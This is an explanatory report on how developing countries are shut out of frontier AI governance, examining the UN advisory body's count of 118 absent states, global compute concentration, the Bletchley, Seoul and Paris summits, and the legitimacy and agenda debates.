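# Developing-country critiques of frontier AI governance, 2023–2026

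## Which countries say they are shut out of AI governance, and what are they shut out of?

AI governance is the laws, standards, treaties and voluntary commitments through which governments try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. International governance has grown quickly since 2023, and rich states have done most of the drafting. Many people in Africa, Asia and Latin America object that others are writing rules their countries will have to live with.

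*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, are gaining ground without the involvement of most of the countries they will affect. Imran Khalid, a columnist in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, writes that developing states take part in the OECD and the G7 mainly as "passive observers". *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls developing countries "rule-takers" and says that fewer than 10% of the world's AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South.

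The UN has counted 118 countries outside the main AI governance discussions, whether or not they have complained. No agreed list exists of the countries that say they are shut out, and this count is the nearest substitute.

### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now. A general-purpose model can do, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. Task-specific systems do one job, such as checking photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. AI has helped check more than 600,000 people in India for the disease this way, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts the UN brought together to assess the evidence on AI. A country can benefit a good deal from task-specific AI without having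 any part in frontier AI.

Superintelligence would be AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed test for it.

"Global South" and "developing countries" both refer to the mostly poorer states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which they define as countries in those regions and the Caribbean that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have been racialised as minorities. They make exceptions for China, which they list with the United States, Canada and Britain as having a disproportionate share of the world's computing resources, data and expertise, and for India, which they single out for its growing AI capabilities. Both countries still claim membership of the Global South.

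Even without those two, the group is very mixed. Brazil is the only South American country where any of the big cloud companies in a 2025 Oxford study offers AI computing, and it draws 88% of its electricity from renewable sources, which gives its government bargaining power when foreign firms look for sites. It also has data centres that compete with farms for water. None of the cloud companies in the study offers AI computing in Chad, a low-income country. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to figures cited by Okolo and Raji. A Brazilian negotiator therefore has reason to care about the terms on which data centres are built, while a Chadian negotiator has reason to put electricity and internet connections first. Brookings discusses the Gulf states together with the rest of the South, although Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has put more than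 $40 billion into AI. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC, describes a growing flow of data-centre projects to several emerging markets, particularly in Asia and parts of Latin America.

### A seat, computing power, access

People who say a country is shut out may mean that it has no seat in the bodies that write the rules, lacks the computing power to build models, or cannot count on using models that others build. A country can have one of these problems without the others.

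A seat is a formal part in making rules, through membership of the body, a vote or a role in drafting. It is less useful if nobody in the delegation can assess the proposals. The United Nations panel's members think that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. They also point out that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards, who may use a model and when to release it. No government forum gives a country a part in those decisions.

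Computing power, or compute, is the stock of specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Running a model, called inference, can use less advanced hardware than training. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. Money alone does not guarantee access, because one company has 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in an early map of where cloud companies keep their AI chips, assume that states with such chips on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI. If they are right, a country without computing power also gains less from a seat in AI governance talks.

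Access is the ability to use models from elsewhere, and its benefits and risks depend on how developers release those models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025. Developers released 45 of them through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that the developer keeps and can cut off. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that foreign companies' customers may see their access "conditioned, restricted, or revoked" as geopolitics shifts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can take it back, and sensitive data can stay in the country. However, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. A large open-weight model also needs hardware to run on, so using one still depends on having computing power.

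Access to AI is usually measured by how many people use it, though use also depends on skills, electricity and language. According to Microsoft figures cited by Brookings, 24.7% of the working-age population in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Khalid's column puts the North's rate at more than double the South's, but the ratio in Microsoft's figures is about 1.75. The product also differs by language. According to the UN panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

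OECD data suggest that membership in international forums and domestic AI computing power do not always go together. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* examined six large cloud providers and found hardware fit for training advanced models in 13 OECD countries, and hardware fit only for running them in 4 more. The other 21 of the OECD's 38 members had no public cloud AI computing at home from those six companies. China has the world's second-largest stock of AI computing but belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. South Africa has four AI data centres, as many as South Korea or Australia, but iAfrica reports that foreign firms own all of them.

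These forms of exclusion need different remedies, because a country can have a vote in the UN General Assembly and still lack chips, or have a cheap subscription to an American model and still have no vote on AI governance.

### How concentrated computing power is

According to a Brookings commentary of June 2026, only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres. The figure almost certainly comes from the Oxford study *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, which examined nine cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. It counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them. Accounts of the study give different numbers of countries, perhaps because they drew on different versions of the paper: 32 in The Decoder's *African and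 South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, 33 in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* and 34 in Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty*. ITPro and Deloitte agree that 24 countries had hardware for training. South Africa was the only African country where these companies had any AI chips.

The census covers only nine companies' public cloud sites, and the paper acknowledges that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity. It would not include government supercomputers or clusters that firms keep for their own use. The Decoder's claim that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the computing power for training modern models is probably right in direction, but it is stronger than such a census can support. The count is also a year older than the article that brought it back to attention.

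Estimates of regional shares are rougher. Brookings puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of global AI computing capacity. An analyst in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* puts Africa alone at roughly 0.2%, which would leave nearly all of the 3% in Latin America. Africa's share of data centres of every kind is slightly higher, at 0.6% of world capacity for 20% of the world's population, according to industry association figures in *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The decimals in these estimates don't deserve much weight, but all of the estimates put the share at a tiny fraction of the world total.

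Counting sites makes computing power look more evenly distributed than it is. China has almost as many AI cloud regions as the United States, and the gap between them appears only when the sites are weighted by computing power. The UN panel's country shares for the 500 largest known clusters match those in *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI dates its estimate to May 2025, so the figure was more than a year old when the panel published it. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), also by Epoch AI, gives the best estimate of who owns the chips.

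| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, nine providers, 2025 | 26 | 22 | 84 (27 of them in the EU) | ITPro |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, by location, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner, about the end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | the remainder, other American firms included | Epoch AI |
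| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain 1 each | Stanford HAI |

China's 15% is its share of known large clusters, counted by location, while its 5% is a share of all the leading chips sold in recent years, excluding smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The two model counts also differ, possibly because Stanford HAI used a February 2026 snapshot of a hand-picked dataset that Epoch AI keeps adding to. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", since a model can count as notable for its citations or historical interest.

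Developing countries other than China share the 10% for everyone else with Germany, Japan, France and the rest of the rich world, so their own portion is well below 10%. New construction will not change this soon. About three-quarters of the 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings.

Frontier developers are fewer still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top ones, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, all American or American-owned. The median estimates for the five add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in use at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. The smallest of the five, SpaceXAI, used the equivalent of about 615,000. The Indian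 government's subsidised public pool, which Brookings presents as a model for other developing countries, has about 18,000 graphics processors of various kinds. The other serious developers are in China, where Alibaba alone released 11 notable models in 2025, one fewer than Google.

### Where the rules get written

Four kinds of forum matter. The OECD and the G7 choose their own members, though the OECD has admitted Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The G7 consists of seven large, rich democracies, and in the summer of 2026 it included executives of frontier AI companies in its leaders' meeting at Évian, France (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023 and reached Delhi in February 2026, are open to those the host invites and end in voluntary declarations. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is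 open to all 193 member states. Eight of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel are listed under African countries, which is about Africa's share of the world's population. But the panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory (UN News, 2026), and its members serve as individuals. China has recently added bodies of its own, chiefly the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### Timeline

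- **October 2023:** The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, sets up a High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. The nations there commission the scientific review that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, later bring up to date.
- **July 2024:** The African Union releases its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy.
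- **September 2024:** The UN advisory body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity*. UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that includes a commitment to create a scientific panel on AI.
- **July 2025:** China proposes WAICO.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the scientific panel, as Onmanorama (2026) notes in its account of the panel's origins.
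- **16–20 February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it the first opportunity for the Global South to lead on AI governance.
- **June 2026:** The American cut-off of access to AI models abroad.
- **1 July 2026:** The UN panel releases its preliminary report.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
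- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine states found WAICO in Shanghai. Guterres speaks in the same city on 17 July, at the opening of China's annual AI conference, according to a photograph caption in McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026).
- **2027:** The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due, according to the United Nations (2026).

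## Did the UN advisory body show that most countries were excluded?

It showed that most countries were absent, but not that they were excluded. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compared the membership of seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none of them. Some of the 118 may have asked to join and been refused, while others may never have applied or may have declined an invitation, and the count does not distinguish between these cases.

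### The members and how they worked

Guterres announced the body on 26 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley Park summit. According to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* web page, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The members did not represent their governments or employers. They described the final report as a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point in it.

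The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives the post and nationality of every member but one. Fourteen members came from the Western European and Others Group, the UN's regional bloc for western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Eleven came from the Asia-Pacific group, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from eastern Europe. The list gives no nationality for the remaining member, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

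That is a fairly wide spread, but nationality is a poor guide to where the members worked. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google who co-chaired the body, is listed under Zimbabwe. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, is listed under Albania, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer is listed under New Zealand.

The members published an interim report in less than two months, consulted for five months, and produced the final report in less than three. The consultation included 18 sessions on particular subjects, with more than 500 experts, and more than 250 written submissions. Their evidence leaned towards rich countries, though the imbalance was milder than the one they reported. Of the 47 engagements in 2024 that the advisory body lists, it labels 15 as European, 7 as North American and 2 as African. The 15 include a dialogue between the OECD and the African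 Union. The members also commissioned a survey of 348 AI experts, half of whom were nationals of the Western group, which has 15% of the UN's member states.

### How they got to 118

The sample consisted of seven initiatives that cross regional boundaries and sit outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty (2022–2024)
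- the Ministerial Declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, or GPAI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy and research (2022)
- the G7 Ministers' Statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

The advisory body counted how many of the seven initiatives each UN member was party to. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were party to all seven. Two states were in six initiatives, five were in five, seven were in four, ten were in three, 23 were in two and 21 were in one. The remaining 118 were in none. More than half of the 75 states in at least one initiative were in only one or two.

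| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share in none | In at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% | 29 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% | 22 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% | 10 |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% | 6 |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% | 75 |

The regional split is the strongest part of the finding. In Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, 117 of 141 states were in none of the seven initiatives, compared with 1 of 52 in the other two regional groups. The gap would remain even if many individual countries were misclassified.

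The published figure does not name the six African states that were in at least one initiative. Going by well-known memberships, they should be South Africa (through the G20), Egypt (which adheres to the OECD principles), Senegal (through GPAI), and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda (which signed at Bletchley). This reconstructed list matches the total of six, but the names still need checking against the signature lists.

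### Weak points in the count

One of the two headline numbers, the seven states party to every sampled initiative, is nearly worthless as evidence of exclusion. The sample includes a G7 statement, and the G7 has only seven member states, so the number could not have been higher. It shows only that every G7 member also joined the other six initiatives.

The sample also has some double counting. As *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes, the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles, so two of the seven initiatives overlap in content as well as in membership. Neither problem changes the count of 118 countries that belong to none of the initiatives. Double counting raises the scores only of countries that already belong to at least one, and dropping the G7 statement would not add to the 118, because all seven G7 members belong to another initiative in the sample.

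A more serious problem is that the count gives equal weight to very different kinds of involvement. A state gets one point whether it spent two years negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty, endorsed a declaration at a two-day summit, or adopted the OECD's principles after the OECD's members had written them. If exclusion means not helping to draft the rules, some of the 75 "included" states were excluded too, and 118 is probably an underestimate.

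Counting signatures can also overstate exclusion, because some countries choose not to sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, declined to sign in Seoul six months later and signed again in Paris in 2025. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, where more than 60 countries endorsed the final statement. A count of signatures would show the United States as missing from Paris, even though it was not excluded.

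Small and poor states also decline to join initiatives, or never get around to applying. The advisory body acknowledges in a footnote that the OECD principles, the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI and the Council of Europe convention are all open to countries beyond their founders. It argues that joining later may not deliver representation quickly or widely enough while a few countries and companies go on making the decisions. That is fair, because signing a finished text gives a country less say than helping to write it. But at least some of the 118 countries could have raised their score by applying. Researchers would need records of invitations, applications and refusals for each initiative to distinguish these countries from those that were kept out, and the count includes none.

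Counting states also exaggerates how many people live under rules their government had no part in writing. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the G20, so none of them is among the 118, and the group's share of the world's people is much smaller than its 61% share of the world's states. The number of states is the right measure for questions about votes in the General Assembly.

The members had some evidence that countries' absence affects what governments discuss. They argued that the main initiatives neglect subjects that matter to under-represented regions, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war, citing their expert survey. The survey asked respondents to rate, from one to five, their concern that various harms would grow substantially worse within 18 months. Experts from outside the Western group were slightly more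 worried about 12 of the 14 harms. The gap was 0.20 points for discrimination and 0.17 for states' use of AI in armed conflict.

The largest gaps, each about a third of a point, were for inaccurate AI output in critical fields and unintended autonomous actions by AI systems. The second gap is surprising if one expects worries about loss of control to be mainly Western, though unintended autonomous action was still one of the two harms that experts outside the West worried about least. The respondents were also invited experts rather than a population sample, so the survey is weak evidence of what absent governments would have said.

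### A partial recount

The count depends on which texts the advisory body included and how it defined a country's involvement. It left out regional agreements and three texts adopted through the UN system: two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and the 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It also did not treat a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was.

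These exclusions leave out a lot of activity by developing countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists an Arab AI strategy and ethics charter, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union's continental strategy, and declarations that Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed in Santiago and Montevideo. A state could have worked on several of these and still scored zero.

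The sample also omits China's initiatives, although China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, early enough to be included. About 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in the initiative's workshops, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though China has not published a full list of participants. A related Group of Friends on AI capacity building attracted representatives of around 100 states.

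A proper recount would compare the list of 118 countries with the signatories of each text. Only that would show how many of the 118 have since signed the Delhi declaration of February 2026 or joined WAICO. Arithmetic still gives limits for some of the alternatives.

| Change to the count | States left in none |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 118 |
| Add the General Assembly resolution of March 2024 | 0 |
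| Add UNESCO's Recommendation | 0, or very close to it |
| Treat the African Union Commission's support for the Paris statement as covering all its member states | 70 at most |
| Add WAICO's 29 founders | at least 89 |
| Add the roughly 100 states in China's Group of Friends | between about 18 and 93 |

The first figure is zero because the Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously. The second is almost certainly zero because nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, though an exact figure would require its 2021 membership list. The African Union figure is the 118 minus all 48 African states.

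For WAICO, the limit assumes that every founder came from the 118, but at least one presumably did not, since China is in the G20. For the last row, only 75 states are outside the 118, so if around 100 joined the Group of Friends, at least 25 must have come from the 118. Probably many more did, because few Western governments are likely to have joined. But attending meetings of such a group is a much looser commitment than signing a declaration, so the two should not really carry the same weight.

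The zero group can be anything from 0 to 118 countries, depending on what counts as taking part. The advisory body left out UN texts, as the title of its figure states. There is a decent argument for this choice, because every state belongs to the UN and counting a universal UN text would not separate states with influence from states without. The choice also suited a UN body that was about to recommend new UN institutions. The 118 is best read as the number of states outside the selective, mostly Western-led initiatives of 2019 to mid-2024. It is sound for that purpose but old, and the body's members expected their survey of governance arrangements to be out of date within months.

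### Other counts

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh present a second count beside the UN's. The Global Index for AI Safety 2025 covered 40 countries and found that only 6 (15%) had signed all five of the international AI safety texts it considered. The UN body counted seven out of 193, or less than 4%, but the two shares are hardly comparable because the countries and the texts differ. As quoted, the index gives the number of countries that signed all five texts but not the number that signed none, so it can neither confirm nor contradict the UN body's figure of 118. The index's count of six also leaves out any government that rejected a single text on principle.

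Their repetition of the UN figure is also not independent support for it, because Zeng Yi and four of the contributors to the newer work sat on the advisory body. The newer work also overstates the finding by stating that only seven countries "have participated" in the seven initiatives and that 118 were completely absent, which leaves out the 68 states that took part in some but not all of them.

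The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) instead examines 734 AI policy instruments issued up to 2024 by governments, companies and non-profit groups in 78 countries and regional organisations. The instruments collected by the Brazilian think tank range from laws and national strategies to voluntary commitments, and only 4% are binding laws or agreements. The Global South's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, which could suggest that the gap is closing quickly.

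The detailed figures are less encouraging. The institute's definition of the Global South includes China, Singapore and the Gulf states. India accounts for 25 of South Asia's 26 instruments. Sub-Saharan Africa's output rose from 3 instruments in the second half of the 2010s to 12 in the first half of the 2020s, while the United States has 131 in the database. If the database covers no more than 78 countries, at least 115 UN members have no entry. Some of those missing entries will be gaps in the data, as the institute warns, because governments differ in how much they publish.

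None of this measures whether a country takes part in international talks. A country with a careful national strategy may have no role in drafting international agreements, and one that signs a summit declaration may have no AI policy at home. But the database suggests that many of the absent states had little AI policy to bring to a negotiation, which would help explain why some never applied. Comparing Igarapé's countries with the names of the 118 would be an easy way to test that.

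### What the body recommended

The advisory body made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI, which would report every year on capabilities, opportunities and risks
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, open to all UN members
3. an AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and standards and find the gaps
4. a capacity development network, linking training centres that would offer expertise, computing power and data
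5. a global fund for AI, to pay for computing power, models and data in countries that cannot afford them
6. a global AI data framework, with common rules on where training data comes from and how developers may use it
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The members connect the first three proposals (the panel, the policy dialogue and the standards exchange) with the representation gap, but only the dialogue would include every government. Governments would use it to compare policies, discuss the panel's findings and, if they chose, report serious AI incidents, but it would have no power to make rules. The panel could usefully give a health ministry in a poor country the same assessment of AI that a rich government gets, though no say over rules. The standards exchange would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and scientists.

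Recommendations 4 to 6 deal with computing power, skills and data. They affect representation only indirectly, by making a seat more useful to the country that holds it. The members estimated that an adequate fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions, which is less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. To argue for the fund, they claimed that no developing country hosts any of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. This claim presumably does not count China as a developing country, and the members acknowledged in a footnote that most such clusters lack the graphics chips that advanced AI needs.

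The recommendations would create a universal forum alongside the seven sampled initiatives without opening any of them to new members. The count leaves out anything done through the UN, so it would still be 118 if governments had fully carried out all seven recommendations. Governments have since acted on the first two, and UN Geneva (2026) reported the nomination of the panel's experts in February 2026.

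Guterres had also asked the members to consider a new international agency for AI. They decided not to recommend one because they thought a large new institution would be hard to build and the risks did not yet require it. They said they might reconsider if AI systems seemed likely to become impossible to control or contain, if systems were used that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of superintelligence. Such an agency might monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their obligations. The members thought that any red lines on AI could be enforced only with both monitoring and worldwide support, which would give the 118 countries a role they did not have at Bletchley or Seoul.

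## What do the critics object to, and how do defenders of small groups answer?

Critics make four main objections to letting a small group of states write the rules for frontier AI. They argue that people who bear the risks should have a say in the rules, and that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from jobs, language and the harms AI already causes. They also argue that safety rules would keep the leading countries ahead, and that rules fail if most states never accepted them. Defenders reply that a few states host nearly all the developers and can agree much faster on their own.

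Only the legitimacy objection is mainly about membership. A forum open to every UN member could still focus on the wrong subjects, hold back latecomers to AI or adopt rules that nobody enforces.

### Three summits

The summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris are a useful test of these arguments because each host had a large say in whom to invite and what to discuss.

The idea for the Bletchley summit came partly from AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. That month all three also endorsed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June. The UK government said its aim was to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier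 of development". In 2018 a House of Lords committee had also suggested a London summit, but on the ethical use of AI.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only signatories among Africa's 54 states, and Brazil and Chile the only ones among the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Asian signatories included China, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, along with richer states such as Japan, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, had expected South Africa to attend, but it is not on the government's guest list or among the signatories.

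Britain chaired the meeting and issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) as its own statement. In the months before, it gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders", according to a government statement on the UK Parliament website. The summit's declaration has no drafting history, so readers cannot tell whether Kenya or Chile changed any of the text. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a separate statement on safety testing, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on how the summits should develop.

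| Summit | Host | Taking part | Main declaration | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | All of them endorsed it; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Safety of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | The same participants, according to Velasco and colleagues | China did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
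| Paris, February 2025 | France | More than 90 countries expected | More than 60 countries endorsed it, without the United States or Britain | AI's benefits, work and culture as well as safety |

Seoul cannot have added many African signatories, because the UN advisory body found only six African states across the seven initiatives it sampled, which included Seoul's declaration. The figure of 90 for Paris is a forecast that Velasco and colleagues made before the summit.

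Few developing countries belong to the network of AI safety institutes, through which government testing bodies work together. In early 2025 its members were nine countries and the EU's AI office. Kenya was the only African member, and no Latin American country belonged, nor did China or India. The Bletchley summit also led to an international advisory panel for a regular report on the science of frontier AI, now called the International AI Safety Report and chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A seat on that panel lets a country help judge the evidence but not draft declarations.

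### The case for a small group

The best argument for a small group is that any rule on how developers train or test frontier models has to work on a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and their home governments are best placed to inspect or punish them. If the United States and China agree, the absence of 150 other countries changes little about how frontier models are trained, and support from those countries could not make up for a lack of agreement between the two.

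Small groups have also acted quickly. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, and by November the United States and China had both endorsed its declaration. Six months later, in Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to adopt safety frameworks for their most advanced models.

UN talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging comparison. Government experts have met every year since 2017, but in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) calls their progress halting at best and says disputes over definitions in particular have held it up. The essay reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who thinks small, informal groups of like-minded states can help settle norms that can later support wider cooperation.

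Velasco and colleagues compare four ways of choosing who attends the AI summits, from letting the host decide to admitting every country. They accept that universal membership would bring the broadest legitimacy, but they expect it to make decision-making unwieldy and agreements weaker. They add that poorer countries already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI issues, and that the summits need not duplicate their work.

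They recommend two tracks. In Track 1, leading AI states would negotiate on advanced AI, with leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. In Track 2, countries invited by the host or a committee of Track 1 members would hold a broader discussion of AI in the public interest. The tentative list for Track 1 has 15 countries and the EU, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America. Seven developing countries that signed at Bletchley (Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda) would move down to Track 2.

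The speed of small groups looks less impressive because the declarations and company promises they produced were all voluntary. The agreement also did not last long. Chesterman notes that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes and the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name.

The weapons talks are also a poor argument for leaving out weak states. According to Chesterman, the more capable governments were of deploying such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. The governments most likely to stall are therefore the powerful ones, which would be in any group of AI leaders.

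### Legitimacy

The legitimacy objection has two premises. Frontier AI can harm people in countries that have no part in building it, and people exposed to a serious risk should have a say in the rules that govern it. If both are true, a few states cannot legitimately set the rules alone. The governments at Bletchley accepted the first premise when they described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature".

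Okolo and Raji want developing countries to have a significant role in originating agreements. They do not count an invitation to the sidelines or a signature on a finished text as inclusion. They also object to a "glaring absence" of leadership from these countries at the summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, appeals to the principle of "nothing about us without us". Young advocates from the organisation Encode in Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Lebanon, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan wrote it with two American co-authors before the Paris summit.

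Defenders can point out that the Bletchley signatories govern well over half of the world's people, since they include China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. This is a reasonable answer to critics concerned with how many people had a government at the talks. It doesn't address Zambia's lack of representation, because neither Nigeria nor Kenya, which also signed, has a mandate to speak for Zambia.

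Britain left out many rich countries as well. By early September 2023 it had invited only six of the EU's 27 member states, UKTN reported, and the same six later signed. But the EU itself attended, so the other 21 had some representation. The government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), does not include the African Union, but it does include one of the union's bodies, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The government listed the European Commission under "multilateral organisations" and the African Commission under "academia and civil society".

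The two-track proposal would widen the gap. Track 1 members would choose the hosts and set the agenda on advanced AI, and only they could bid to host a summit. Velasco and colleagues want hosting to rotate between regions, but their tentative list of Track 1 members includes no African or Latin American country, so the rotation would have to skip both regions. They acknowledge that a select group reduces legitimacy, and they want the membership criteria reviewed from time to time. All 30 people who wrote the memo work at institutions in Europe, North America or China.

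The critics have the stronger argument. Defenders give good reasons for including the leading AI states, but those reasons do not explain why Kenya or Brazil has to be excluded. A group of 30 is still small, and it agreed on a text at Bletchley with both countries present. Universal membership would answer most of the objection, but it would not fully satisfy Okolo and Raji, because even then a few powerful delegations could write the text and present it to everyone else for approval.

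### Agenda

According to the agenda objection, ministers and officials have limited time, so time spent at summits on speculative catastrophes leaves less for lost jobs, languages that models handle badly, the people who label training data, and discrimination that is already happening. Those problems matter more to most poor countries, so the choice of subject favours rich ones before negotiations begin.

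*From Turing to Tomorrow* attributes part of this argument to Helfrich, who in 2024 criticised the focus on frontier AI for directing effort towards speculative national-security risks. The UN advisory body similarly complained that the main initiatives neglect some subjects.

The Bletchley Declaration partly supports the critics. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though they did not use the word "extinction", and they called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias critically important. But their agenda for further work had only two items, both on frontier risk: building shared evidence about the dangers, and developing policies to manage them. Employment appears only in a list of areas where AI is already in use, and the text contains nothing on languages or data workers.

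The guest list was somewhat broader than the agenda. It included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for work on present harms. However, only two of the 46 academic and civil-society bodies on it are recognisably African or Latin American: the African Commission and the National University of Córdoba.

Later hosts broadened the summit agenda. Seoul put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, and France added tracks on the future of work, innovation and culture. Paris was still only a partial gain for critics who thought the focus on catastrophe was crowding out present harms. Chesterman reports that many attendees found the meeting less like a forum on managing AI than a trade show promoting it. Governments that give less time to extreme risks may use that time to attract investment rather than to address present harms.

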